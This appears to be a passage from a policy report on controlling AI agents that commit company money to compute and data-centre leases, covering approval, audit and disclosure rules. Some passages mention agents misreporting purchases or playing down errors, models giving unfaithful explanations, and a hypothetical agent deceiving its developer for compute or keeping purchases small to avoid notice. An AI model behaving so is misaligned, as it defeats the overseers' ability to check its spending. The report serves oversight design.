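Because of separation of duties, four people took part when the invented company bought its eight servers. A researcher asked for them, the finance director approved the order, a worker at the loading dock counted the boxes and an accounts clerk paid. A dishonest researcher would have needed help from the other three, each of whom would have risked their job. The rule also catches honest mistakes, because the finance director is less attached to the purchase than a researcher who has spent two weeks on it.

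A company could assign the four separated duties to four AI agents and still follow the wording of the rule. But if all four run on the same model, a sentence in a supplier's quote that misleads one will probably mislead the others. The agents also can't be fired for misconduct, as employees can. And an engineer who can edit the instructions of all four effectively holds all four roles.

The value of a second check depends on how often both checkers miss the same bad order. If each misses a share *p* of bad orders, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

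p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10 percent of problems and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent of problems get through both. That share rises to 6.4 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to the full 10 percent if the correlation is 1, because the second check then adds nothing.

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study didn't test purchase approvals, but it suggests that an approving model from another developer would catch fewer of a purchasing agent's mistakes than one might hope.

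Giving the approving agent different information probably helps more. It should get the quote directly from the supplier instead of reading the buying agent's summary, and it should have its own credentials and a different administrator. Ordinary code can do the checks that need no judgement, such as confirming that a supplier is on the approved list. A person should approve any large order.

### Matching order, delivery and invoice

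A three-way match works because the order, the delivery record and the invoice come from different people. If one AI agent writes the order and confirms delivery, the match can still catch an inflated invoice, but it can't catch missing servers if the agent orders eight, receives six and records eight.

When a company rents compute, it receives no physical goods to count. The cloud provider measures how many hours the company used and bills from the same measurements, so both the delivery record and the invoice come from the provider. The company can get some independent evidence by keeping its own log of which jobs ran on which chips, and by running a short test program to check that the chips are as fast as promised.

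A data-centre lease is even harder to audit, because the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the space. The invoice could match the lease every month for ten years while the hall stands empty. Someone has to check separately whether the company is using the space.

A match can also miss important changes to the terms. Zhang describes a hypothetical platform that moves an order for electronic parts to a second supplier during a shortage. The parts arrive on time but under a different warranty. Weeks later, more of them turn out to be defective. A check of price and quantity would have found nothing wrong.

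### Capital projects and the board

Companies usually treat a new building as a capital project. A sponsor writes a business case that sets out the need, the cost, the alternatives and the expected return. Finance staff check the figures, and an investment committee releases money in stages, perhaps first for design, then for equipment with long delivery times and then for construction.

The largest projects go to the board of directors. Many boards keep a written list of decisions they won't delegate, known as matters reserved to the board. The list typically includes major capital projects, large borrowings and guarantees. Directors can ask others to prepare these decisions, but they remain responsible for making them.

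This process starts only when somebody recognises that there is a project. An AI agent that leases ten halls, rents chips and orders generators may file each purchase separately rather than as one project. It may also bypass the investment committee unintentionally, because companies usually count rented cloud compute as an operating cost and many committees review only capital spending. The 64-chip rental described earlier, at $1.3 million for a year, could therefore avoid a review that buying the same chips would have triggered.

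A better trigger for board approval is the total exposure of everything that serves the same purpose, whatever its accounting category. If the invented company's board had to approve any project with a total exposure above $10 million, the first of the ten data-centre leases would need approval, because it costs $20 million over its term. If the $10 million threshold applied to annual cost instead, the company could sign five leases without board approval.

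Boards meet a few times a year, so they often approve a general plan and let managers carry it out. Under that approval, an AI agent could order new phases of a facility long after the reasons for the plan had changed. The board can reduce this risk by limiting the number of phases, setting an expiry date and requiring a new decision if demand falls below the forecast. It should also have finance staff calculate the exposure from the signed contracts, especially if an AI agent drafted the board paper.

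### What an approver needs to see

An approver can reject a bad project only if the request makes the project visible. Take the seventh of the ten leases, before any rent has fallen due. The AI agent might truthfully describe it as 0.9 MW of data-centre space for $2 million a year, which is within its limit. The approver needs considerably more:

| What to show | Seventh lease |
|---|---|
| Whole project | One of ten halls for a single facility, which will also need chips |
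| Total exposure | $24.4 million including minimum electricity charges, or about $171 million with the six earlier leases |
| Linked orders | The six leases, and any equipment orders that depend on this one |
| Alternatives | Rent chips by the month, wait for a trial in the first hall, or lease nothing |
| Exit cost | $4 million in rent for this lease, $28 million for all seven |

The figures shown to the approver should come from the company's register of signed contracts, since an AI agent that misread the lease would also get the total wrong. The alternatives need the most care, because an approver offered a choice of three data halls can spend an hour picking the best without asking whether the company needs a hall at all. For a large purchase, someone other than the agent should add at least one alternative, and one option should always be to buy nothing.

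### How well people review automated recommendations

Much of the best evidence on how people handle large numbers of automated recommendations comes from medicine. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of automated drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so doctors were often right to override them, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless alerts can easily dismiss an important one too.

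People also follow bad recommendations. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent. A finance director who knows little about data centres may be closer to the least experienced radiologists.

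Rare errors are particularly easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for target objects in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

At two minutes each, reviewing 200 purchase requests a day takes one person six hours and forty minutes. If 1 percent are bad and the approver misses 30 percent of those, three bad purchases get through in a five-day week. None of these experiments involved purchase orders, so the real numbers could be quite different. But approvers probably wouldn't stay alert through 200 nearly identical requests, since radiologists and baggage screeners have trouble with similar work.

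The most useful remedy is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. A manager could approve a month's budget for small orders and then check a sample, leaving more time for long contracts. A company can also measure how well approvers pay attention. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a finance department could similarly plant a few faulty requests, as long as it stops them before they reach a supplier.

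### The AI review of Veterans Affairs contracts

A company with too many requests may be tempted to let another AI system read them first. The US government tried something similar in 2025, when Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. A presidential order had given the VA 30 days to review all its contracts.

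ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions given to the AI model. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract as "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancelable, or not munchable. Both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words.

The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37.4 billion in total, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. An official who sorted the list by value would therefore have started with many of the wrong contracts. The correct figures were already in public databases such as USASpending, and Lavingia could have retrieved them with ordinary code.

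He had told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but hadn't given it enough information to recognise them. It flagged internet service for VA offices. It also labelled one contract munchable after recording every detail of it as "not found". That contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The script should have sent any contract with missing details to a person.

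Lavingia said he knew other people would vet his list, and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The script therefore only recommended cancellations. He also had to use an older model that the department had already paid for. A current model could read the whole contract, but it would still have had to guess what "core medical" services meant.

This case is a warning for anyone who plans to have AI check compute contracts, because the clauses that determine total exposure, such as renewals, minimum charges and termination fees, often come well after the first 2,500 words. ProPublica also noticed that the instructions corrected past errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts. A company could make the opposite mistake by correcting its approving agent only when the agent blocks an order someone wanted, and after enough corrections the agent would approve almost anything.

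### Records that let an auditor reconstruct a purchase

An auditor who examines the seventh lease a year later needs to know who delegated the authority, which limit applied, what the AI agent knew and who approved the contract. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of records for any action with outside consequences:

| Record | For the seventh lease |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Which AI agent acted, who delegated the authority, and its scope |
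| Rule and decision | The version of the spending limit, and whether the check passed |
| Situation beforehand | The budget, supplier list and contract register as they stood |
| Proposed action | The landlord, rent, length and guarantees |
| Approval or exception | Who approved it, or who overrode the rule |
| Outside effect | The number of the signed lease, or the email that accepted it |
| Link to the full log | Every step, with optional proof that the check ran |

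An AI agent might pause for approval before a purchase but record only that it received approval, without saving the approver's identity or the state of the budget. Even if the purchase was proper, an auditor could not confirm it.

To find out what information the AI agent had, the auditor needs the documents the agent received, because the supplier's website may have changed since then. The log should also name the model version. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that irrelevant cues, such as examples in which the right answer was always option A, could change a model's answers. The models then gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the cue. Newer models may mention such cues more often, but an auditor should still check the explanation against the inputs.

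The AI agent must not be able to alter these records, even if nobody suspects it of dishonesty. Vendo recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and Luna played down its scheduling mistake. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes routing an agent's important interactions through a separate layer of software that enforces the rules and produces the audit records, so that control doesn't depend on the agent's restraint. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of these mechanisms.

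The company can keep the log in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. Each entry can also contain a digest of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the digests, so the internal auditors should regularly save the latest one somewhere else. The saved digests also help detect tampering by the employees who run the AI agent, who may have more reason to alter the log than the agent does.

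### Who reads the records

A company can keep a complete log and learn nothing from it if nobody is assigned to read it. Even a written audit finding can have little effect. Six years after auditors warned the US National Archives about split purchases, it still hadn't carried out their recommendations.

Each record therefore needs a named reader, a schedule and a power to act:

| Reader | What they read | How often | What they can do |
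|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who set the agent's task | New orders and running servers | Daily | Stop the agent |
| Finance department | New commitments and total exposure for each project | Weekly, and at once for long contracts | Freeze the agent's spending authority |
| Internal auditors | Overrides, changed limits and a sample of complete purchases | Quarterly | Report directly to the audit committee |
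| Board's audit committee | Largest exposures and unresolved findings | Every meeting | Require managers to withdraw the authority |

This schedule is only a suggestion, and a company with a single small AI agent would need less. The internal auditors should be able to reach the audit committee without going through the finance director, who may have approved the purchases they are questioning. (External auditors and regulators see much less of this material.)

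Monthly reports are too slow for the finance department to oversee an AI agent's spending. Zhang points out that companies designed their purchasing controls around human review, while automated systems can make in seconds a decision that used to take days. An AI agent could sign ten leases, each longer than a year, between two monthly reports. If every contract of that length triggered an alert, finance would know after the first.

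### Government contracting authority

US federal agencies have stricter rules than most companies about who may commit money. A contracting officer holds a warrant, a written certificate that states any limits on their authority. Before issuing one, the agency considers the person's experience, training, judgement, character and reputation. The officer can then sign, manage and end contracts within those limits. An agency can't issue a warrant to an AI agent, but the agent could prepare a contract for an officer to sign.

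A second rule reserves "inherently governmental functions" to officials. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, has traditionally listed examples such as deciding what the government will buy, approving contract documents, and awarding or terminating contracts. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so the list's wording may change, but a regulation can't override the statute.

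The drafters wanted to stop agencies from outsourcing these decisions to contractors and weren't thinking about software. But an AI agent isn't a federal employee either, so the same reasoning should apply. One exception in the traditional list allows an agency to let a contractor buy supplies at prices within set ranges and under other reasonable conditions. That looks a lot like spending authority for an AI agent, though using it for a data centre would be hard to justify.

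These rules guarantee a human signature but not careful review, because an officer who signs hundreds of contracts prepared by an AI agent has as much trouble staying attentive as any other reviewer.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. It has much less legal power than its title suggests. *Albania's Diella* (Imeri, 2025) quotes a presidential decree that makes the prime minister responsible for establishing and running the virtual minister, and notes that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers don't mention AI. Tirana Times also reports that the decree put Rama directly in charge of Diella.

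Albania has a law that allows AI in public purchasing, in force since March 2024. Officials plan to use AI to estimate contract values, draft specifications, evaluate bids and handle complaints, according to European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026). However, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) finds that the law doesn't make clear who is accountable for the AI. By June 2026 the government had approved the terms of reference for its new electronic purchasing system, which describe what it wants to buy, but the presentation mentioned no finished system.

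The timetable has remained vague. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government announcement from the Media and Information Agency, gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year, probably 2027. On 17 November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) calls a virtual assistant. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama promises that the process will be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders can check every page.

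The plans Rama presented that day give AI a supporting role. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, while Diella will manage a virtual file for each business so that bidders no longer have to collect the paperwork. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government won't delegate purchasing exclusively to Diella. None of these accounts describes Diella awarding a contract, so Albania isn't yet an example of a government letting an AI agent commit public money alone.

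Albania's AI minister, Diella, may be a better example of why separation of duties has to cover the people who build the AI. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the director and deputy director face charges, but that prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August. Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders. Still, the people who write its instructions could favour a bidder by changing how it scores bids. They have personal interests, even if Diella, as Rama has stressed, does not. An agency that runs such a system shouldn't use it to judge its own tenders.

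### Whether compute should always need a person's approval

Many companies require special approval for certain categories of purchase, such as legal advice or guarantees, whatever the price. Compute is a good candidate because an AI agent can use extra servers for its own task, unlike office furniture. The agent is then in effect both the requester and the user, so a human approver has more to check.

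Waiting for approval can raise the price of a contract. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose by about 3 cents a week. At that rate, each week of waiting would have added about $17,000 to the $1.3 million price of the 64-chip contract. Week-long reviews would therefore pay for themselves if more than about one in 78 stopped a completely useless contract. This estimate leaves out losses from delaying the work and the risk that another customer takes the chips, but most reviews of a single contract shouldn't need a week.

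A rule that covered every purchase of compute would be much harder to defend. Many companies already use ordinary software that adds servers when website traffic rises and removes them when it falls. A person who had to approve each change would soon be clicking through hundreds of requests a day, and the website might fail while waiting for approval. Koch and Wellbrock give a similar example, in which a ban on all suppliers outside the catalogue blocks a legitimate emergency purchase.

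The category is also hard to define. A supplier could sell the AI agent a "data analysis service" that consists mostly of rented chips. A company could partly address this by classifying purchases by what the supplier provides rather than by the product's name, but nearly all software includes some compute, so the rule needs a lower limit on how much compute counts.

A sensible compromise is to require a person's approval for any new cloud account, minimum term, guarantee, data-centre lease or purchase of chips, whatever the amount. For hourly rentals, a person would approve a pool with a maximum cost and an end date, and the AI agent could start and stop servers within it. When the pool runs out, the agent should have to report what it did with it and ask for a new one, so that temporary spending doesn't continue indefinitely without review.

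## What regulators, investors and other outsiders can see

Landlords, lenders, auditors, utilities and regulators all receive some information about large computing facilities, so one of them may notice a large commitment that a company's own controls miss. They usually learn what the company signed or built, but seldom whether a person or an AI agent made the decision.

The table below describes US practice unless it names another place. The entries for lenders and suppliers reflect common contract terms, which vary.

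| Observer | What triggers a report | Threshold | Delay | Would the record show that an AI agent decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditors | The yearly audit, plus lighter quarterly reviews at public companies | Amounts large enough to matter to readers of the accounts | Weeks to more than a year | Only if they read the company's approval log |
| Securities regulators and investors | A major contract, new debt or the end of a quarter | Important to a reasonable investor | Four business days, or 40 to 45 days after the quarter | No |
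| Lenders | A regular report or a breach of the loan's terms | Negotiated in the loan | Days to months | No |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | A new account or an order | Any order | None | Perhaps, if the agent identifies itself |
| Grid operators | An application for a connection | Varies, with extra duties from 75 MW in Texas | Often years before opening | No |
| Local planning bodies | An application for a permit or rezoning | Local rules | Before construction, but sometimes after equipment orders | No |
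| AI regulators | A very large training run or a serious safety incident | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | About two weeks | Only if it was part of an incident |
| Researchers using satellite images | Visible construction | A large site | Weeks to months after work starts | No |

### Contracts a public company must report

Item 1.01 of the SEC's *Form 8-K* requires a company whose shares trade on a US stock market to report any material contract it makes outside the ordinary course of business, normally within four business days. A contract is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding whether to invest. Contracts that normally go with the company's kind of business count as ordinary, so a software company rarely has to report that it is renting servers.

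The SEC's (2023) rules on exhibits limit this exception. A company must still report a material contract that its business substantially depends on, such as one that supplies most of its compute. It must also report a purchase of property or equipment worth more than 15 percent of its fixed assets, a material lease of property described in its filings, and most material contracts with its own directors or officers.

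Some of these limits apply to each contract separately, so splitting a purchase can weaken them. If a company has $200 million of fixed assets, a single $36 million order for chips is 18 percent of that and would exceed the 15 percent limit. Three $12 million orders from different suppliers are 6 percent each, and the company wouldn't depend on any one supplier for most of its chips. An AI agent that spread its orders to get better prices could have this effect without trying to hide anything.

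Disclosure rules are stricter for leases and loans. Under Item 2.03, a company has to report material long-term debt and material lease obligations even if they are routine for its business. The four-day reporting period starts when the company signs an enforceable agreement, which can be years before the lease appears on the balance sheet.

Item 2.03 also requires a company that takes on many small obligations under one financing programme to report them once they become material together. Ten leases under one master agreement with one landlord might count as such a programme. A company's lawyers could more easily argue that ten leases with ten landlords should be assessed separately, though a cautious lawyer would probably add them up anyway, because investors would care about the total.

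The filing period can begin before any executive has read the contract. An executive's knowledge of a deal can start the period only when the company is liable under the deal but neither it nor an affiliate is a party to it. A company could therefore miss a filing deadline because its AI agent signed a lease on Monday and nobody in the legal department knew about it by Friday.

A company can still make several kinds of large commitments without filing a Form 8-K. According to SEC staff guidance (2017, last updated in 2024), a contract that becomes material only after signing doesn't need a report under Item 1.01, though the company must file it with its next periodic report. An automatic renewal doesn't trigger Item 1.01 either. Under Item 2.01, a company must report asset purchases outside the ordinary course of business that exceed 10 percent of its total assets, counting a series of related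 purchases together. But building a property, or buying materials to build it, doesn't count as a purchase of assets under that item.

When a company files, it discloses the date, the parties and the important terms. It may black out immaterial terms in the attached contract if publishing them would probably help competitors, although the SEC can ask for the full text. The form has no field for the person or AI agent that chose the supplier.

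### Leases that start in later years

Most investors learn about data-centre leases from a sentence in the notes to a company's accounts. Fortune (2026) quotes one from Alphabet, Google's parent company, about leases that had not yet begun, which would start between 2025 and 2031 and last from one to 25 years. The total for these leases rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in one quarter. A reader can tell that Alphabet added at least $18.7 billion of leases, but not how many it signed, where the buildings are or who approved them.

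Oracle's similar note, as quoted by TechRadar, gives one total of $248 billion for leases of 15 to 19 years, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. The total had grown by 148 percent in three months. BTW Media reports that at the end of June 2026 Meta had $279 billion of leases that hadn't begun, up from $183 billion in March, and that it signed about $68 billion more in July. If an AI agent at Meta had signed the ten leases from the earlier example, their $200 million would have been less than 0.1 percent of the June total.

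Such leases at the five largest US buyers nearly tripled during 2025 to $662 billion, by Moody's count. By late October 2026 the figure was about $1.3 trillion, plus $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments, according to Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian summary of Bloomberg's count. The purchase commitments include content licences at Alphabet and Amazon and some consumer hardware at Meta, so an analyst can't treat the whole $1.9 trillion as spending on data centres.

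These notes may soon appear less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies file one half-year report instead of three quarterly ones. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), the half-year report would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, as quarterly reports are now. If a large company signs a lease on 15 January and doesn't file a Form 8-K, investors currently learn of it by about 10 May. Under the proposal they might not learn of it until 9 August.

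*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three investor and adviser bodies warned that the SEC's proposal to scale back quarterly reporting would widen information gaps. Companies argue that fewer reports would save money and distract managers less. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* notes that lenders can demand up-to-date figures as a condition of the loan. Small shareholders can't, so the gap would probably open between these groups of investors.

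A second proposal would narrow a requirement on external auditors, who at larger public companies must give an opinion on the company's controls over financial reporting as well as on its accounts. The audit of those controls is one of the few outside checks that might uncover a way for contracts to bypass the finance department. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) explains that the SEC would exempt companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion, and would give every newly listed company at least five years before the full requirements apply. About 81 percent of public companies would fall below the threshold. The five-year period would seem to cover even a newly listed AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. Both plans were still proposals on 23 November 2026, and the law firm expected final rules in early 2027.

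A company with no publicly traded shares or bonds usually files none of this. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's ledger of compute contracts, shows the difference. The newsletter used Anthropic's prospectus to sort the company's contracts into $441.7 billion that Anthropic largely can't cancel and $218 billion that it can partly cancel. OpenAI has no public filing, and most of its $730.4 billion has no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can estimate what it has promised to pay but not what it would cost to cancel. The totals also depend on what the newsletter counts. Its figure for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, well below the $900.9 billion in the prospectus.

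### What special-purpose companies and confidentiality agreements hide

The special-purpose companies that fund construction also spread the evidence across several sets of accounts. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a company called Beignet Investor, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80 percent of it and Meta owns 20 percent. Beignet borrowed about $27 billion to build the site, and none of those loans appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet. Meta shows its stake and its lease, and describes its guarantee in the footnotes. Quinn Emanuel estimates that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets this way in under two years. (The law firm hopes to win work from the lawsuits it predicts, but the deals themselves are well documented.)

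A single building can involve many companies. TeraWulf owns a site in upstate New York. Fluidstack leases it and runs chips there for AI customers, and Google has promised to pay a termination fee or take over the lease if Fluidstack can't pay. A visitor to the site would not learn of Google's promise. Google has made more than $5 billion of such promises for Fluidstack's leases.

Someone who reads every filing can learn more about special-purpose companies than the phrase "off balance sheet" suggests. Item 2.03 also covers guarantees, and if a guarantee is material, the company has to report the most it might have to pay, without subtracting anything it hopes to recover. The SEC's staff also counts contracts signed by a subsidiary. But it's unclear whether this applies to a company that outside investors own and control, as Blue Owl does with Beignet, so a purchase order that Beignet signed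 might never appear in a filing by Meta.

Investors who read the filings can still be surprised by how much a company later borrows. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and lenders then arranged a $38 billion package for two data centres tied to the company. In January 2026 bondholders sued, alleging that Oracle hadn't told them how much more debt its AI projects would need.

Confidentiality agreements hide information earlier, before there is anything to file. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million of tax breaks for a data centre whose developer called itself Sharka LLC. *The Washington Post* reported the following year that Sharka was Google. City officials knew a great deal about the building, but residents didn't know Google was involved, so they couldn't ask the company about it.

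Newer deals can have the same effect without a code name. Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) describes intermediaries who take an option on land, arrange the grid connection and then sell both together to a data-centre developer. Until that sale, the utility may know only the intermediary. The law firm also says that developers often order equipment before settling on a site, under contracts that allow delivery to any of several places or to storage. Local planners can't see that spending because no locality has received an application yet.

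The same report advises companies to decide who may learn about a dispute before agreeing to private arbitration, since investors, lenders, insurers and sometimes regulators may need the information. A company that renegotiates these terms with each supplier could name its own auditors among the people allowed to receive information. Otherwise, an AI agent that accepts a supplier's standard confidentiality clause might promise to keep a contract from the people meant to check it. Most standard clauses allow legally required disclosure, and many allow disclosure to professional advisers, but the agent would have to read the clause to know what it allows.

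### Rules on cloud customers, energy and AI models

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the US government about any computing cluster they owned in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, and to give its location. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most other rules cover training a model or running a site, so a company can contract for a great deal of compute before any of them apply.

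| Rule | What it concerns | What triggers a report | Would signing the ten leases count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, now revoked | Owning compute | A cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | No. Each hall could reach about 1 percent of that |
| Proposed US identity rule for cloud providers | Renting compute, and training by foreign customers | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | No |
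| EU data-centre energy reporting | Running a site | At least 500 kW of computing equipment | No, though the operator would report a large enough site once it ran |
| EU AI Act | Training a model | More than 10²⁵ operations in total | No |
| California's frontier-model law | Training and using advanced models | Publication duties and serious safety incidents | No |
| New York's frontier-model law | Training and using advanced models | Publication duties and serious safety incidents | No |
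| Illinois's audit law | Developers' safety practices | An outside audit | Probably not |

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department appears never to have finalised it. Providers still check customers' identities to prevent fraud and comply with sanctions, but they don't verify who sends commands from an approved account.

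Data centre operators in the EU report each site's power, energy use, water use and other technical details once a year, by 15 May. The EU publishes national totals, not figures for individual sites. In a shared building, the landlord would normally handle much of the reporting. The data could help a regulator notice a large rise in a country's data centre electricity use, but would be a poor way to find one tenant that had rented too much space.

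Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. Since developers plan large training runs months ahead, they may have to notify before training ends. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 7 million chip-hours. That would cost about $16 million at the one-year rental price used earlier. The 64-chip rental would take more than twelve years to reach the threshold.

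If someone filled the ten halls with chips, their 9 MW could run about 4,300 GB300s, by SemiAnalysis's ratio of chips to power. Training one model on all of those chips at 40 percent of their top speed would pass the EU threshold in about a month. That is a lower limit, because training one model across halls in ten different towns would be awkward. The $200 million commitment would therefore come well before the notification, and there would be no notification if the company used the chips to run existing models instead of training one.

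California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. An AI agent that deceived its developer to get more compute might appear in one of these reports if the developer judged the risk serious enough, but an agent that leased ten data halls through a misunderstanding would not. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar focus but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

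Illinois has added outside audits. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own safety plan would have a reason to examine purchases if the plan covered them. A developer that wanted this scrutiny could include rules on AI agents' spending authority in its plan. California's requirement to publish the plan would then let outsiders see those rules, but not whether anyone followed them.

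### Who would learn about the ten leases

Suppose the invented company trades on a US stock market and has $500 million of assets. On 15 January its AI agent signs the ten leases with ten landlords, for halls in existing US buildings that will be ready a year later. Each lease amounts to 4 percent of the company's assets, which the lawyers might call immaterial, but together they amount to 40 percent, which is plainly material.

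| When | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Each landlord | The terms of its own lease |
| Four business days later | Investors and the SEC | All ten leases, if the company's lawyers know about them and add them up |
| By about mid-May | Investors | Probably one total for leases that haven't begun |
| At the next regular report | Lenders | The new obligations, if the loan's terms cover leases |
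| Early the following year | External auditors | The contracts they examine, and who approved them if the log is complete |
| After the halls open | Utilities | Higher electricity use in ten buildings, usually under the landlords' names |

Local planners and satellite researchers would learn nothing, because nobody would construct a building. AI regulators would also learn nothing unless the company later trained a very large model. The grid operator might see ten existing customers use somewhat more power.

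The landlords are the first outsiders to learn of the project, but each sees only one-tenth of it. One of them might ask for financial accounts or a guarantee, and that request could reach a person at the company. A landlord might also notice that it had dealt only with software, but it would have little reason to tell anyone.

Everything in the second row depends on the company knowing what it has signed. If the agent accepted the leases by email and nobody entered them in the contract register, the lawyers couldn't report them, and the quarterly total could be wrong as well. An auditor might eventually find the leases by looking at deposits, or at rent paid after the year ended.

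### Whether a large facility is too physical to miss

A facility of 100 MW or more is very hard to hide. It needs a grid connection, hundreds of workers to build it and usually several permits. In Texas, a developer that wants 75 MW or more must tell the utility whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside.

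Residents now also scrutinise data centre projects. Perkins Coie lists local pauses on new data centres in at least eight states, lasting from 45 days to a year where it gives a duration. It also describes Arizona city councils that unanimously rejected large projects after local campaigns. A developer that wants to build in these places has to explain its plans in public.

Outsiders have also found things that the paperwork left out. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial images of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the company had applied for a permit for 15. The county and the press could then ask about the other 20. Such cases are good reason to think that somebody would find a secret facility of this size.

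The photographs couldn't show who had ordered the turbines. They would have looked the same if an AI agent had chosen the turbines and an employee had approved the order without reading it. Observers assume that a company's managers decide what it builds, and until now that has been correct. If a planning board asks why a site needs 100 MW, a lawyer or consultant will answer, and may have got the explanation from the agent.

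Physical evidence also tends to appear late. When a satellite photographs the foundations, the owner may already have signed leases for the chips and ordered switchgear two years before. Outsiders can still stop the building, but the company may owe most of the exit costs anyway. Grid applications come sooner and would give better warning if utilities didn't treat many of them as confidential.

Outsiders mostly can't spot facilities of a few megawatts by their physical size, because they occupy existing buildings whose owners rent space to many tenants. An AI agent that kept to purchases this small could build up a large total exposure without any new construction for outsiders to photograph.

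### Reporting commitments that an AI agent began

A government could close part of this gap by requiring companies to report large commitments that an AI agent initiated. The report might give the total exposure, the project, the limit that applied and who gave final approval, if anyone did. If the threshold were $10 million in total exposure, a company would have to report the first of the ten leases within days. Investors would no longer have to wait until May for a total that leaves out the agent's role.

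Preparing the reports would cost little compared with the contracts. The SEC estimates that an average Form 8-K takes 8.41 hours to prepare. Ten reports of similar length would take about 84 hours, or roughly $17,000 at $200 an hour, for leases that cost $200 million. Competitors might learn where a company was leasing space, but a regulator could receive the reports in confidence and publish only totals.

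Deciding what counts as "initiated" is much harder. If the rule covers every purchase where an AI agent compared quotes, it may soon cover nearly every purchase, and regulators would learn little from the reports. If it covers only contracts that no person approved, a company can avoid it by having an employee click "approve". That could be an improvement if the employee reads the contract first, but the evidence on alert fatigue suggests that many employees wouldn't.

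A narrower rule would probably work better. It could require companies to record, for every contract above the threshold, who or what proposed it, who approved it and when, and to show that record to their external auditors and the board's audit committee. A well-run company needs this information anyway. The auditors could report a pattern, such as an AI agent proposing most of the year's data-centre leases, without anyone having to decide whether the agent "initiated" a particular lease. The public would learn less, and the rule would not cover companies without an outside audit.

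### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, with access to staff, models and internal records. Of the arrangements discussed here, only this one could regularly let outsiders learn why a laboratory bought something. An evaluator could compare a compute order with the task an agent was working on, read the agent's messages to the supplier, and ask the employee who approved the order what they had understood about it.

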